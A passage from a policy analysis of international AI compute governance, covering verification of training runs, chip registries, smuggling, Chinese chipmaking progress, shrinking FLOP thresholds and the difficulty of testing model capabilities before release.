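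Checking a declared training run is easier than establishing that no undeclared run took place. To show that there was no other run, an operator would have to account for its chips' time. The cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent of top speed. If the operator can prove that the chips spent 70 per cent of their time answering users' requests, they could have performed about 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the remaining 30 per cent at that speed, just under a threshold of 10²⁶. But at 45 per cent of top speed, they could have performed 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, so the proof would fail. Inspectors would therefore have to assume a high speed and demand an account of nearly all the chips' time.

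Proving what the chips were doing for that 70 per cent is difficult. Inspectors could repeat a random part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match, but no such data centre exists. Software can also tell training from other work by patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody was trying to fool them. Scher and Thiergart explained how a state might do that. If training typically keeps chips 40 per cent busy and inference 20 per cent, a developer could slow its training until it looked like inference. The run would then need twice as much time or twice as many chips, which a government might well accept.

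A developer can also stay officially below the threshold. It might train an existing model further in a way that does not count as a new run, use a large model to teach a smaller one, enlarge a model after the first run ends, or let the finished model use more computation on each answer. Adding up related runs would close some of these gaps, but only if inspectors could tell that the runs were related.

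Expert bodies have disagreed about how soon states could check such reports. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a scientific advisory brief, judged it possible, now or in the near future, to verify the amount of computing power, its location and its division between training and inference. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford-led report, judged that rules on what data centres compute are unverifiable today and would become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. The Oxford-led report deliberately assumed a worst case in which developers can train across scattered sites with little loss and the rules cover even secret military and intelligence work. The UN's view is reasonable for a less determined opponent, but the pessimistic assumptions are the safer guide between Washington and Beijing. A first stage could therefore ask for notice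 of training runs from the outset, but could not treat the absence of a notice as evidence that no run had taken place.

### Work that must start years early

The Oxford-led team expected the five years to be spent on special-purpose verification equipment inside data centres and on a data centre that both sides have checked and that can process confidential material without leaking it. Scher and Thiergart drew up a longer list of mechanisms that governments would have to start work on well before they needed them. The table gives their estimates, except the figures for the on-chip counter, which come from Ansari.

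| Mechanism | What it would allow | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processor sealed in a box with an existing chip | Recording or restricting what the chip does | 1–3 years |
| The same security built into new chips | Stronger protection against tampering | 2–5 years, including the time to replace older chips |
| On-chip counter of operations | Measuring FLOP instead of relying on a developer's figure | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |
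| Data centre that both sides trust | Repeating declared work without revealing it | Possibly years of joint work |
| Chips usable only for inference | Letting companies serve models while ruling out training | At least 2 years, then mass production |
| Protection of model weights against state theft | Keeping models at known sites where inspectors can watch their use | Possibly many years |
| Tracking of existing chips and the supply chain | Fewer chips of unknown ownership | Needs an early start, though the registry itself takes under a year |

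If development of the on-chip counter began in January 2027, most chips in use would have one sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari argues that the counter need only reveal tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors put on equipment, since an inspector learns something from a broken seal. That standard would probably shorten the work, because making a chip show that someone has opened it is easier than making it impossible to open.

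Until such devices exist, direct access can serve many of the same purposes. Inspectors can read a developer's code if no processor is available to verify it, and operators can cut the power to chips whose use nobody can check. Scher and Thiergart were somewhat optimistic for this reason. But it also means that the methods available first are the most intrusive, which affects whether any government would accept them.

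### Chips made before the registry begins

Most entries in the table are engineering projects, which money can speed up. But if a seller kept no record of who bought a chip, nobody can reconstruct it three years later.

Let S₀ be the number of AI chips in the world today, and suppose the stock grows by a factor g each year. A registry that records every chip made from year T onwards leaves a legacy stock of

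S₀ × gᵀ

chips without a production record, and each further year of delay multiplies that number by g. The value of g is uncertain. Ansari reports that the computation behind leading training runs has doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. That figure also reflects longer runs and runs that occupy a larger share of the world's chips, so the stock itself probably grows more slowly. The table starts from the 20.2 million chips that Epoch counted and shows three assumed growth rates.

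| Start of registry | Legacy stock, g = 1.5 | Legacy stock, g = 2 | Legacy stock, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| In 1 year | 30 million | 40 million | 61 million |
| In 2 years | 45 million | 81 million | 182 million |
| In 3 years | 68 million | 162 million | 545 million |

A large training run needs only a very small part of the legacy stock. Assuming, as before, that an H100 has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 per cent of it, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes about 32,000 H100s, or 0.16 per cent of today's stock. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, takes about 3,200.

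Owners would declare most legacy chips when their governments joined, and sales records would identify many of the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. If all of them performed like H100s, they could supply 31 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or a single run of about 3 × 10²⁷. If the untraced share stayed at 5 per cent and the legacy stock doubled every year, a two-year delay would raise the number to 4 million.

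Owning untraced chips is easier than using them in secret. A million H100s need about a gigawatt of power, which would be very hard to conceal at one site. A state that wanted to cheat would probably use fewer chips. It could spread 32,000 over seven sites, each drawing 5 or 6 megawatts and too small for satellites to detect reliably. Linking the sites would make training less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart thought such a state could easily afford even a 30 per cent increase in cost.

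Chips made before the registry opens become a smaller share of the stock as it grows. If the stock doubles every year, they make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three. That shrinking share could reassure a government that worries mainly about a rival overtaking it, but not one that worries about any model above a fixed level of danger, because the old chips still work and better training methods keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires.

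T in the formula is the year when reliable records begin, which need not be the year when a treaty takes effect. A government could order its chipmakers now to record the serial number and first buyer of every AI chip, without showing the list to anyone. A treaty that entered into force in 2030 could then draw on records from 2027. Delaying this step would do more harm than delaying any other step in the first stage, and it requires the least from a rival. To reassure its future partners, the government could publish a digital fingerprint of the list every few months. The fingerprints would later prove that nobody had altered the list, but not that the entries were true when written. Scher and Thiergart made a related recommendation in 2024, that governments closely follow the resale of H100s and require large cloud companies to report the locations of their AI data centres to their own regulators.

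### The secrecy objection

Reports that show whether a state is complying also reveal other information to its rivals. Daley (2026) argued that this problem can reinforce itself in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks commentary on an agreement to declare large training runs in advance.

The argument begins with political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on why arms control is rare. A state must give inspectors enough access to show that it is complying, but that access may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. This makes AI clusters awkward to inspect, because one building may serve paying customers, a laboratory's research and an intelligence agency. An inspector who asks about chip numbers, connections and network traffic could learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security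 work.

Better analysis of reported data makes violations easier to detect, but it also reveals more sensitive information. A rival could combine harmless-looking figures with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records to work out when a laboratory's next model will be ready. It could also store the figures and wait for better AI to analyse them. A cautious government would therefore hand over less data, which would leave the other side less sure that it is complying.

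Opponents of an agreement can then exploit that uncertainty. When governments were debating a complete nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but experts disagreed about how practical it was, and opponents relied on the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. Daley expected similar disputes over how large a hidden training run monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly. Each demand for more certainty means more access, which revives the fear of spying, so better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

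Daley offered several replies that would slow this cycle without ending it. Negotiators could require the monitoring equipment to separate the compliance result from all other information, and let the inspected state audit what the equipment collected and kept. The soft covers over warheads under New START were a simple way to separate information like this. For AI, researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole regime could do so against a hostile state. Independent teams could also test the claimed ways of cheating and publish how well they work without revealing the methods. The two sides could also run joint trials before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban, though an AI regime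 could hardly wait that long.

The objection applies much more to some reports than others. Yearly production totals reveal little. The address of a very large data centre is hardly a secret from a country with satellites, but the addresses of small or military sites would be new information and would serve as a list of targets in wartime. Notice of a training run shows a rival how fast a laboratory is working, and logs of what the chips computed reveal the most. Governments can reduce the risk a little in advance by keeping AI clusters out of sensitive military bases, as Scher and Thiergart recommended. The objection is a good reason to begin with counts of chips and large sites, and to wait to check workloads until equipment exists that can do so discreetly.

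### What reporting leaves unrestricted

Reporting obligations do not limit how many chips a state acquires or how much computation it uses to train a model. A state could declare a million new chips and a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, admit every inspector who asked, and comply fully. Its rivals would know how much computation went into the new model but not whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

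Daley regarded warning as a weaker bargain than a limit, but one that governments may find easier to accept because they could keep developing AI. If other states learn of an undeclared run only after the developer has trained the model and copied it, the warning comes too late for them to respond. The parties would therefore need rapid inspections during training and penalties agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets.

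Enforcing a limit on training would take more than reporting. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposed a system that could halt training above an agreed amount of computation. It would rely on tracing chips and their buyers, restrictions built into the hardware, and legal controls on who may make, sell and use the chips. In their view, the system would probably collapse if any of these were missing. A registry built for reporting would provide the tracing and leave the other two to later negotiations.

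Disclosure might also make a rivalry worse. A government that learns it is further behind than it thought may spend more, and one that learns its lead is narrow may speed up. An exchange of chip counts would give China an official measure of the American lead, but it would give the United States the locations of Chinese clusters it may not know about, so Beijing could fairly ask for something else in return.

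## How long chip reporting will remain feasible and useful

The argument for starting a chip registry soon depends on two conditions. A few firms make nearly all advanced AI chips, so their sales records cover most of the supply. The most capable models also need a great many of those chips. If either condition changes before governments agree, a registry will be harder to build or less informative.

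### The firms at each step

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. Fabrication plants use these machines to make logic dies, the parts of a chip that calculate. Memory makers stack other dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic die busy. A packaging plant joins the logic die and HBM into a finished chip, often for a designer that owns no plants.

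Few firms carry out these steps. The table's figures for fabrication and memory come from *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The lithography figures come from the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, and the estimate of Nvidia's output comes from Epoch AI.

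| Step | Leading firms | What their records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced type, with 98.7 per cent of the market for the type below it | Which plants are able to make advanced chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips | How many wafers each customer ordered |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron | The most chips a designer could have finished |
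| Chip design | Nvidia, with about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026; Google, AMD and Amazon also have their own | The first buyer of each finished chip |

Design is the least concentrated step in chip production, but Nvidia, AMD and other designers send their orders to TSMC, so one company's records cover most orders.

Chip production outside China should stay concentrated for several years. A new plant takes two to four years to build, and according to CNAS, customers have already booked TSMC's newest production lines through 2028. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, but it would supply the records wherever it made the chips.

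The shortage also makes this a good time to attach conditions to sales. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand was about three times what the company could produce. A chipmaker in that position can make buyers register their chips without losing business. Wei expected supply to catch up in 2027, and once it does, buyers will find it easier to object.

### What China makes for itself

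Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips, none of which would appear in Nvidia's records, amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia.

Such a small share can still support a lot of training. Half of Huawei's chips this year have slower memory and suit only one stage of inference. The rest come to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could in principle complete about 15 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The actual number would be lower because Huawei's software is immature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

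Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else. About 240,000 of this year's chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before American controls took effect or obtained by smuggling, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Under a very optimistic expansion of Chinese memory plants, it would reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, compared with the nearly 100 million that Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

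In China, Huawei and its rival Cambricon are taking over the market as Nvidia retreats, according to Deng (2026) in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect domestic makers to supply 90% of it. If they are right, a registry that relied on Western makers would be fairly complete for the rest of the world but would include few of the new chips in China.

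### Chinese lithography

How soon China could make many more chips, and better ones, depends heavily on lithography. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls have kept all of them out of China. Chinese plants rely on older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These plants can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC reached in 2018, by exposing the same layer several times. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. ASML's delivery and service records would therefore be one of the few outside guides to how many AI chips Chinese plants can make.

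That guide will lose value as China builds its own machines. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. The company plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). ASML makes 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to produce DUV machines in volume within two to five years, but think a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade.

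The AI Futures Project estimated its own dates by matching China's best prototypes to the ASML machines they most resemble and assuming that China would need as long as ASML did to progress from there. A Chinese EUV prototype from early 2025, which has yet to make a working chip, resembles ASML's machines from 2006 to 2008. TSMC first used ASML's EUV machines to make 5-nanometre chips commercially in 2020, about 12 to 14 years later, so China would reach the same point in 2037 to 2039. The same method gives 2033 to 2036 for Chinese DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale. This is later than UBS's date, probably because a factory can produce machines well before chipmakers trust them with their most demanding work.

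Both forecasts rely on ASML's history, but China could progress faster or slower than ASML did. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked for ASML, some used to work there, and a state fund plans to spend $48 billion on chip technology. AI may also speed up simulation and software, which the AI Futures Project considered a large source of uncertainty. However, Chinese suppliers of lenses and light-sensitive chemicals are well behind, and one poor component can delay a whole machine.

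Optimistic Chinese announcements about chipmaking are weak evidence of how long chip reporting will remain feasible. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up unveiled an EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes power and long-term stability as major obstacles. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist in Seoul, says such announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are futile.

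### Smuggled chips and smuggled memory

A chipmaker's records usually end with the first sale. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported that in 2024 a smuggling ring bought $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips and sent them to Malaysia for delivery to China. At roughly $40,000 a chip, that is about 10,000 chips, and the seller would have recorded an ordinary sale.

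Nobody has a good figure for the number of chips smuggled into China. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, left them out of its count of China's stock because they were too hard to quantify.

Epoch estimated memory smuggling from the revenue that two distributors of Samsung's memory publish every month. It treated revenue above the usual level as the proceeds of smuggling, converted it into memory at $15 a gigabyte, and assumed that 80 per cent went to Huawei. By this estimate, smuggled memory went into about 80,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026. Epoch called the estimate highly speculative. CNAS reported that some memory prices rose more than 600 per cent in 2025, so a distributor's revenue could jump without any smuggling.

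Still, a registry of finished chips would miss HBM that has not yet been built into chips. The smaller version of Huawei's newest chip for training and heavy inference uses four stacks of HBM, so a million untracked stacks could go into 250,000 of these chips. They would equal about 125,000 H100s, enough for nearly four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Tracking the stacks should be fairly easy. CNAS noted that only a handful of companies in the world have a use for raw HBM, and recommended selling it only to approved chip designers.

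Fabrication records can also be wrong from the start. According to Epoch, Huawei used a shell company in 2024 to buy about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC, so the order book would have named the wrong customer. Inspectors would have to check who the real buyer was as well as how many wafers left the plant.

### Export rules and location checks

American export licences already produce some of the information a registry would need. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the US government would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and introduced case-by-case review. The conditions include strict customer checks and independent testing of the chips in the United States, according to the law firm Finnegan. According to Tolomia (2026), the bureau confirmed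 in May that sellers also need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Such rules make sellers check a local subsidiary's parent company.

The records cover only legal sales, though, and there may be few of those. In March Nvidia moved production capacity from the H200 to newer chips for American customers because sales to China had stalled. Beijing has reportedly discouraged state-linked firms from buying the H200. The further restrictions Washington announced on 16 November will probably reduce legal sales even more.

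No American law yet requires location verification for chips. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including site inspections, company attestations and timed location signals. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the act in the annual defence bill, with the final text due in December. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

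The bill has gaps as a foundation for a registry. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that it refers to "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It applies to exported chips, so it would provide no information about chips that stay in the United States, which has about three-quarters of the leading computing power. China would hardly accept the bill as a model for a treaty unless American data centres were subject to the same checks.

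### The same ability from less computation

A FLOP threshold is useful only while the size of a training run says something about what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, by choosing better training data, for example, or designing models that waste less computation. Suppose these improvements cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold every year. After n years, a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need

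10²⁶ / 3ⁿ

FLOP. The table also shows how many H100s could do the work in 90 days.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 |

After two years the run is just above the European threshold of 10²⁵, and it drops below it about five weeks later. The data centre also shrinks, to near the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect after one year and well under that size after two. The threefold yearly fall is only an assumption. If the computation halved each year, the figure after two years would be 2.5 × 10²⁵, and if it fell fivefold each year, the figure would be 4 × 10²⁴.

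Newer training methods make the counting harder still. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning. They set the model problems, score its attempts and adjust its weights to favour whatever scored well. Much of the computation in this stage goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. That work can be split among several data centres because the attempts are small and easy to send. A developer could use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on each stage, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, without either stage crossing a threshold of 10²⁶.

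This also weakens two ideas for verification. Software that distinguishes training from inference would classify much of the second stage as inference. Inference-only chips, meant to prevent training, could generate the attempts, so that other chips would be needed only to adjust the weights.

A developer can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, perhaps trying several solutions and keeping the best. The CSIS study cited reports that Chinese developers already train models across distant sites, but suggested that doing so at scale would take a breakthrough that lets the sites work without constantly waiting for one another.

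These changes weaken the rule on notice of training runs much more than they weaken the registry. Reinforcement learning and longer answers still need chips, and a chip count includes those chips whatever they are computing. If a first stage had to drop one of its parts, it would be better to drop the notice of training runs.

### What the most capable models still need

Efficiency gains have not made large clusters unnecessary. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that extending the limits of what AI can do takes more and more computing power, even as reaching any given level takes less. The CSIS study estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 25,000 chips, and that later runs took about 100,000. It cited forecasts that training a single model would take millions of chips by 2030.

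Prices and investment also show that compute is valuable. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, although much faster chips had come out since. Five American companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital investment that year, most of it for AI. Much of that computing power serves customers, so the spending doesn't quite show that the best models need it.

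DeepSeek's R1 model, released in early 2025, is the usual counterexample. It came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model although DeepSeek trained it on weaker chips. Martijn Rasser, a technology policy analyst, saw it as a success for a "fast follower", which adapts what others have already achieved. He thought the next generation of models would still need both efficiency and raw computing power. His reading is fair, but a regime also has to worry about followers, because a dangerous ability is no less dangerous in the second country to get it.

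If both trends continue, with the largest training run growing fourfold a year as Ansari reported for recent years, the largest run would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP today to 1.6 × 10²⁷ in two years. By then, the ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 1.1 × 10²⁵, about 1/144 of the largest run. A threshold still set at 10²⁶ would catch many models that were no longer remarkable and miss new models with the ability that had worried the negotiators.

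Governments could instead set the threshold as a fraction of the largest declared run, which would keep the leading developers covered. Or they could lower it every year so that it kept covering models with a given ability, but by the fourth year the rule would reach anyone with 400 H100s, including many universities and small companies. Which is better depends on whether governments mainly fear a rival's lead or the spread of a particular danger, and they would need to settle that before choosing a number.

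### Using the chokepoint as leverage

CNAS argued that scarcity gives the United States more leverage, and that Washington has "a narrowing window" in which to shape the world's AI infrastructure. It wanted Washington to use this leverage to keep chips from China. A negotiator seeking a registry might instead offer to relax some controls in return for reports, but it is hard to use the same chips for both purposes.

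There is some evidence for critics' claim that the controls have pushed China to build its own supply chain. Chinese chipmakers used to avoid domestic lithography machines because ASML's were better, and in 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had dared to use one. Since the controls began, sales by Chinese makers of other chip tools have risen sharply. TrendForce reported that YMTC, a Chinese memory company that once bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers, is moving towards plants with mostly Chinese tools. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 19 to 14 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026.

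China set out to become self-sufficient long before October 2022, when the main American controls began. It founded its first big lithography company in 2002, and its government has committed well over $150 billion to chips for the years 2014 to 2030. Rasser thought it unrealistic to suppose that China would have stayed dependent on Western technology indefinitely. The controls are, however, slowing China's output this decade. The Council on Foreign Relations found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The controls probably added to Beijing's existing ambition by giving Chinese plants a commercial reason to buy Chinese tools. That will probably make China more independent in the 2030s, when foreign makers' records would reveal less.

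Export controls may also make any chip reporting scheme look like part of an effort to slow China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, traced how governing AI through compute began as a way to prevent misuse by anyone and became a way to slow China. It argued that this shift had blocked an international safety regime. That argument has proved partly right, since Washington and Beijing agreed this autumn to hold a dialogue on AI but kept export controls out of their talks. The Chip Security Act would add to the difficulty, because its stated purpose is to stop chip smuggling to China and a registry would use much the same technology.

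The essay proposed easing controls on inference hardware to build confidence. That concession is larger than it may have looked in 2025, because inference chips can now do much of the computation for reinforcement learning. It might still be worth making if Beijing agreed to declare where the chips were.

### China as a producer inside the registry

A registry could outlast the chokepoint if China joined as a producer and reported its own plants. Beijing probably has much of the information already. According to the Cairo Review essay, its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves AI data centres and tracks the country's computing power. The number of firms is also manageable. SMIC is expected to make most of Huawei's logic dies, and CXMT and XMC supply the domestic HBM.

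Checking their reports would be harder than collecting them. Suppose CXMT declares 4 million good stacks of HBM, enough for 1 million Huawei chips at four stacks each. If inspectors assume that a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, as Epoch does for Huawei's earlier chips, they would expect Huawei to finish 800,000. If only a tenth actually fail, Huawei would finish 900,000 and could declare 800,000 without contradicting the memory figures. The other 100,000 chips would amount to about 50,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under two months. Inspectors would therefore need the actual failure rates, which chipmakers guard closely, or a way to count finished chips as they left the packaging plant.

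The CSIS study, written partly from the viewpoint of a Chinese planner, predicted that Beijing would keep such figures secret. It suggested that China might hide large clusters in places that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters. This is conjecture, but a weaker power has reasons to conceal both how far behind it is and where it is catching up.

Another problem is that Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Beijing does not recognise it as a state. TSMC's figures would have to reach the registry by a route that did not treat Taiwan as a party, perhaps through the companies that order the chips.

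### How much time is left

The supply problem is less urgent than talk of a closing window can suggest. On Epoch's figures, records from makers outside China would still cover more than four-fifths of the world's new AI computing power in 2030, even if China expanded its memory plants very quickly. One forecast puts Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s, which would leave even more time. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

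A country's share of world output may be the wrong measure, however. The CSIS study argued that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips for one developer to match the American leaders, and judged that it could already match runs on 100,000 chips. It projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. The Chinese figure was probably too high, since it included 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025, and Epoch later estimated that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025. But the conclusion would hold even if China had far fewer chips, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only a small part of them. On this view, chip reporting is already less feasible, because some Chinese chips have no foreign record and no registry built today could recover one without Beijing's help.

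The deadlines therefore differ between obligations. A fixed FLOP threshold could lose much of its value within about two years. A record of chips made outside China could start later and still cover most new supply, but more chips would already be untraced. Chinese production can enter a registry only with Beijing's consent, whether this year or in 2030. For now, inspectors could check China's declarations against ASML's records of the machines in Chinese plants and against foreign memory makers' sales, but this check will become less useful each year as Chinese plants switch to Chinese machines and memory.

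## Permission based on testing, and whether it should wait

Governments care about chip counts and notice of training runs mainly as clues to what the resulting models can do. Requiring permission addresses those capabilities directly, by holding a model back until it passes agreed tests. This obligation also needs the most preparation.

### What a permission gate needs

States would first have to agree on the harm they want to prevent. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' own safety rules specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. A treaty could borrow that wording, but governments would have to agree on questions that a company can settle alone, such as how much help counts.

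They would then need a test whose results reflect the harm. A written biology exam is cheap to run, but a model that does well on it may be of little use to someone in a laboratory. The Forum describes a more realistic test, in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without. Testers then compare how often each group succeeds. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 25 of 100 succeed with it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but with groups this small the true increase could plausibly be from 5 to 25 points.

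Because of that uncertainty, if states forbid the release of any model that adds 20 points, this result can't show whether the model passes. Groups of 400 would halve the range but cost four times as much, and testers would have to repeat the exercise for each new model.

The result also depends on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, can take special tools, a lot of time or extra training. A gate therefore needs a standard of effort, such as requiring testers to give the model every aid a capable criminal could. The developer's own staff know best how to do this, but the developer has a reason to hold back.

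The remaining parts are institutional. Foreign testers need secure access to the model, someone has to act as assessor, and a decision rule must specify who acts on the result, how quickly, and how a developer can appeal. A regime could also replace the pass mark with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular use is safe. MIRI points out that airlines, oil and gas companies and makers of medical devices commonly face such requirements. Scher and Thiergart saw the appeal of basing an international agreement on safety cases, but found the idea hard to work with while researchers understand AI safety so poorly.

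### Running tests, sharing results and obeying them

States could adopt testing duties of three strengths, and the weaker ones need only some of these parts.

| Duty | What states must settle first | What a rival learns | Effect of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | Which dangers to test for | That a test took place | Misleads the developer and its government |
| Share results | Also a common method and format | What the model can do | Misleads other states as well |
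| Be bound by results | Also a pass mark, an assessor and a decision rule | Also which releases the gate has stopped | Stops a safe model or permits a dangerous one |

States could adopt the first duty soon, because several leading developers already do what it would require. Anthropic, for example, submits its models before release to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and to Britain's AI Security Institute.

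Sharing results has been harder, even inside one country. This autumn Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, unusually deep access so that it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it did not want to share information that could help other developers.

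The US government has become more secretive too. Days after the June executive order on voluntary testing, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. In August the White House finalised the framework that the order had called for, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the framework still unpublished in September. The US is keeping its testing methods from its own public, so it will be slow to send results to Beijing.

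A state could also bind itself without sharing anything, by blocking its own developers' models based on secret tests. That would reduce the danger for everyone. However, other states would see only that some models were never released, and could not tell whether the state had blocked them or the developers were slow. A binding duty between rivals therefore depends on a working arrangement for sharing.

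### How well testers can measure models

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the horizon on its largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The rest of the update's title describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

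One difficulty is that tests can run out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for one Anthropic model in March, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had completed so much of the test that few tasks were left to show where its ability ended. Adding harder tasks takes a lot of work, because people have to attempt them first. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours uses 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

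The human times are uncertain as well. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured 27 hours could then mean anything from 12 to 62. Testers can therefore describe the trend more confidently than they can say whether a model is above or below a threshold. The trend is enough to support a warning that the next generation will be much more capable, but a permission gate requires testers to place each model above or below the threshold.

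Some abilities cannot be scored against an answer key, so METR also asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers judge them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result means that a testing body cannot yet leave the design of its tests to AI and still depends on a small number of human experts.

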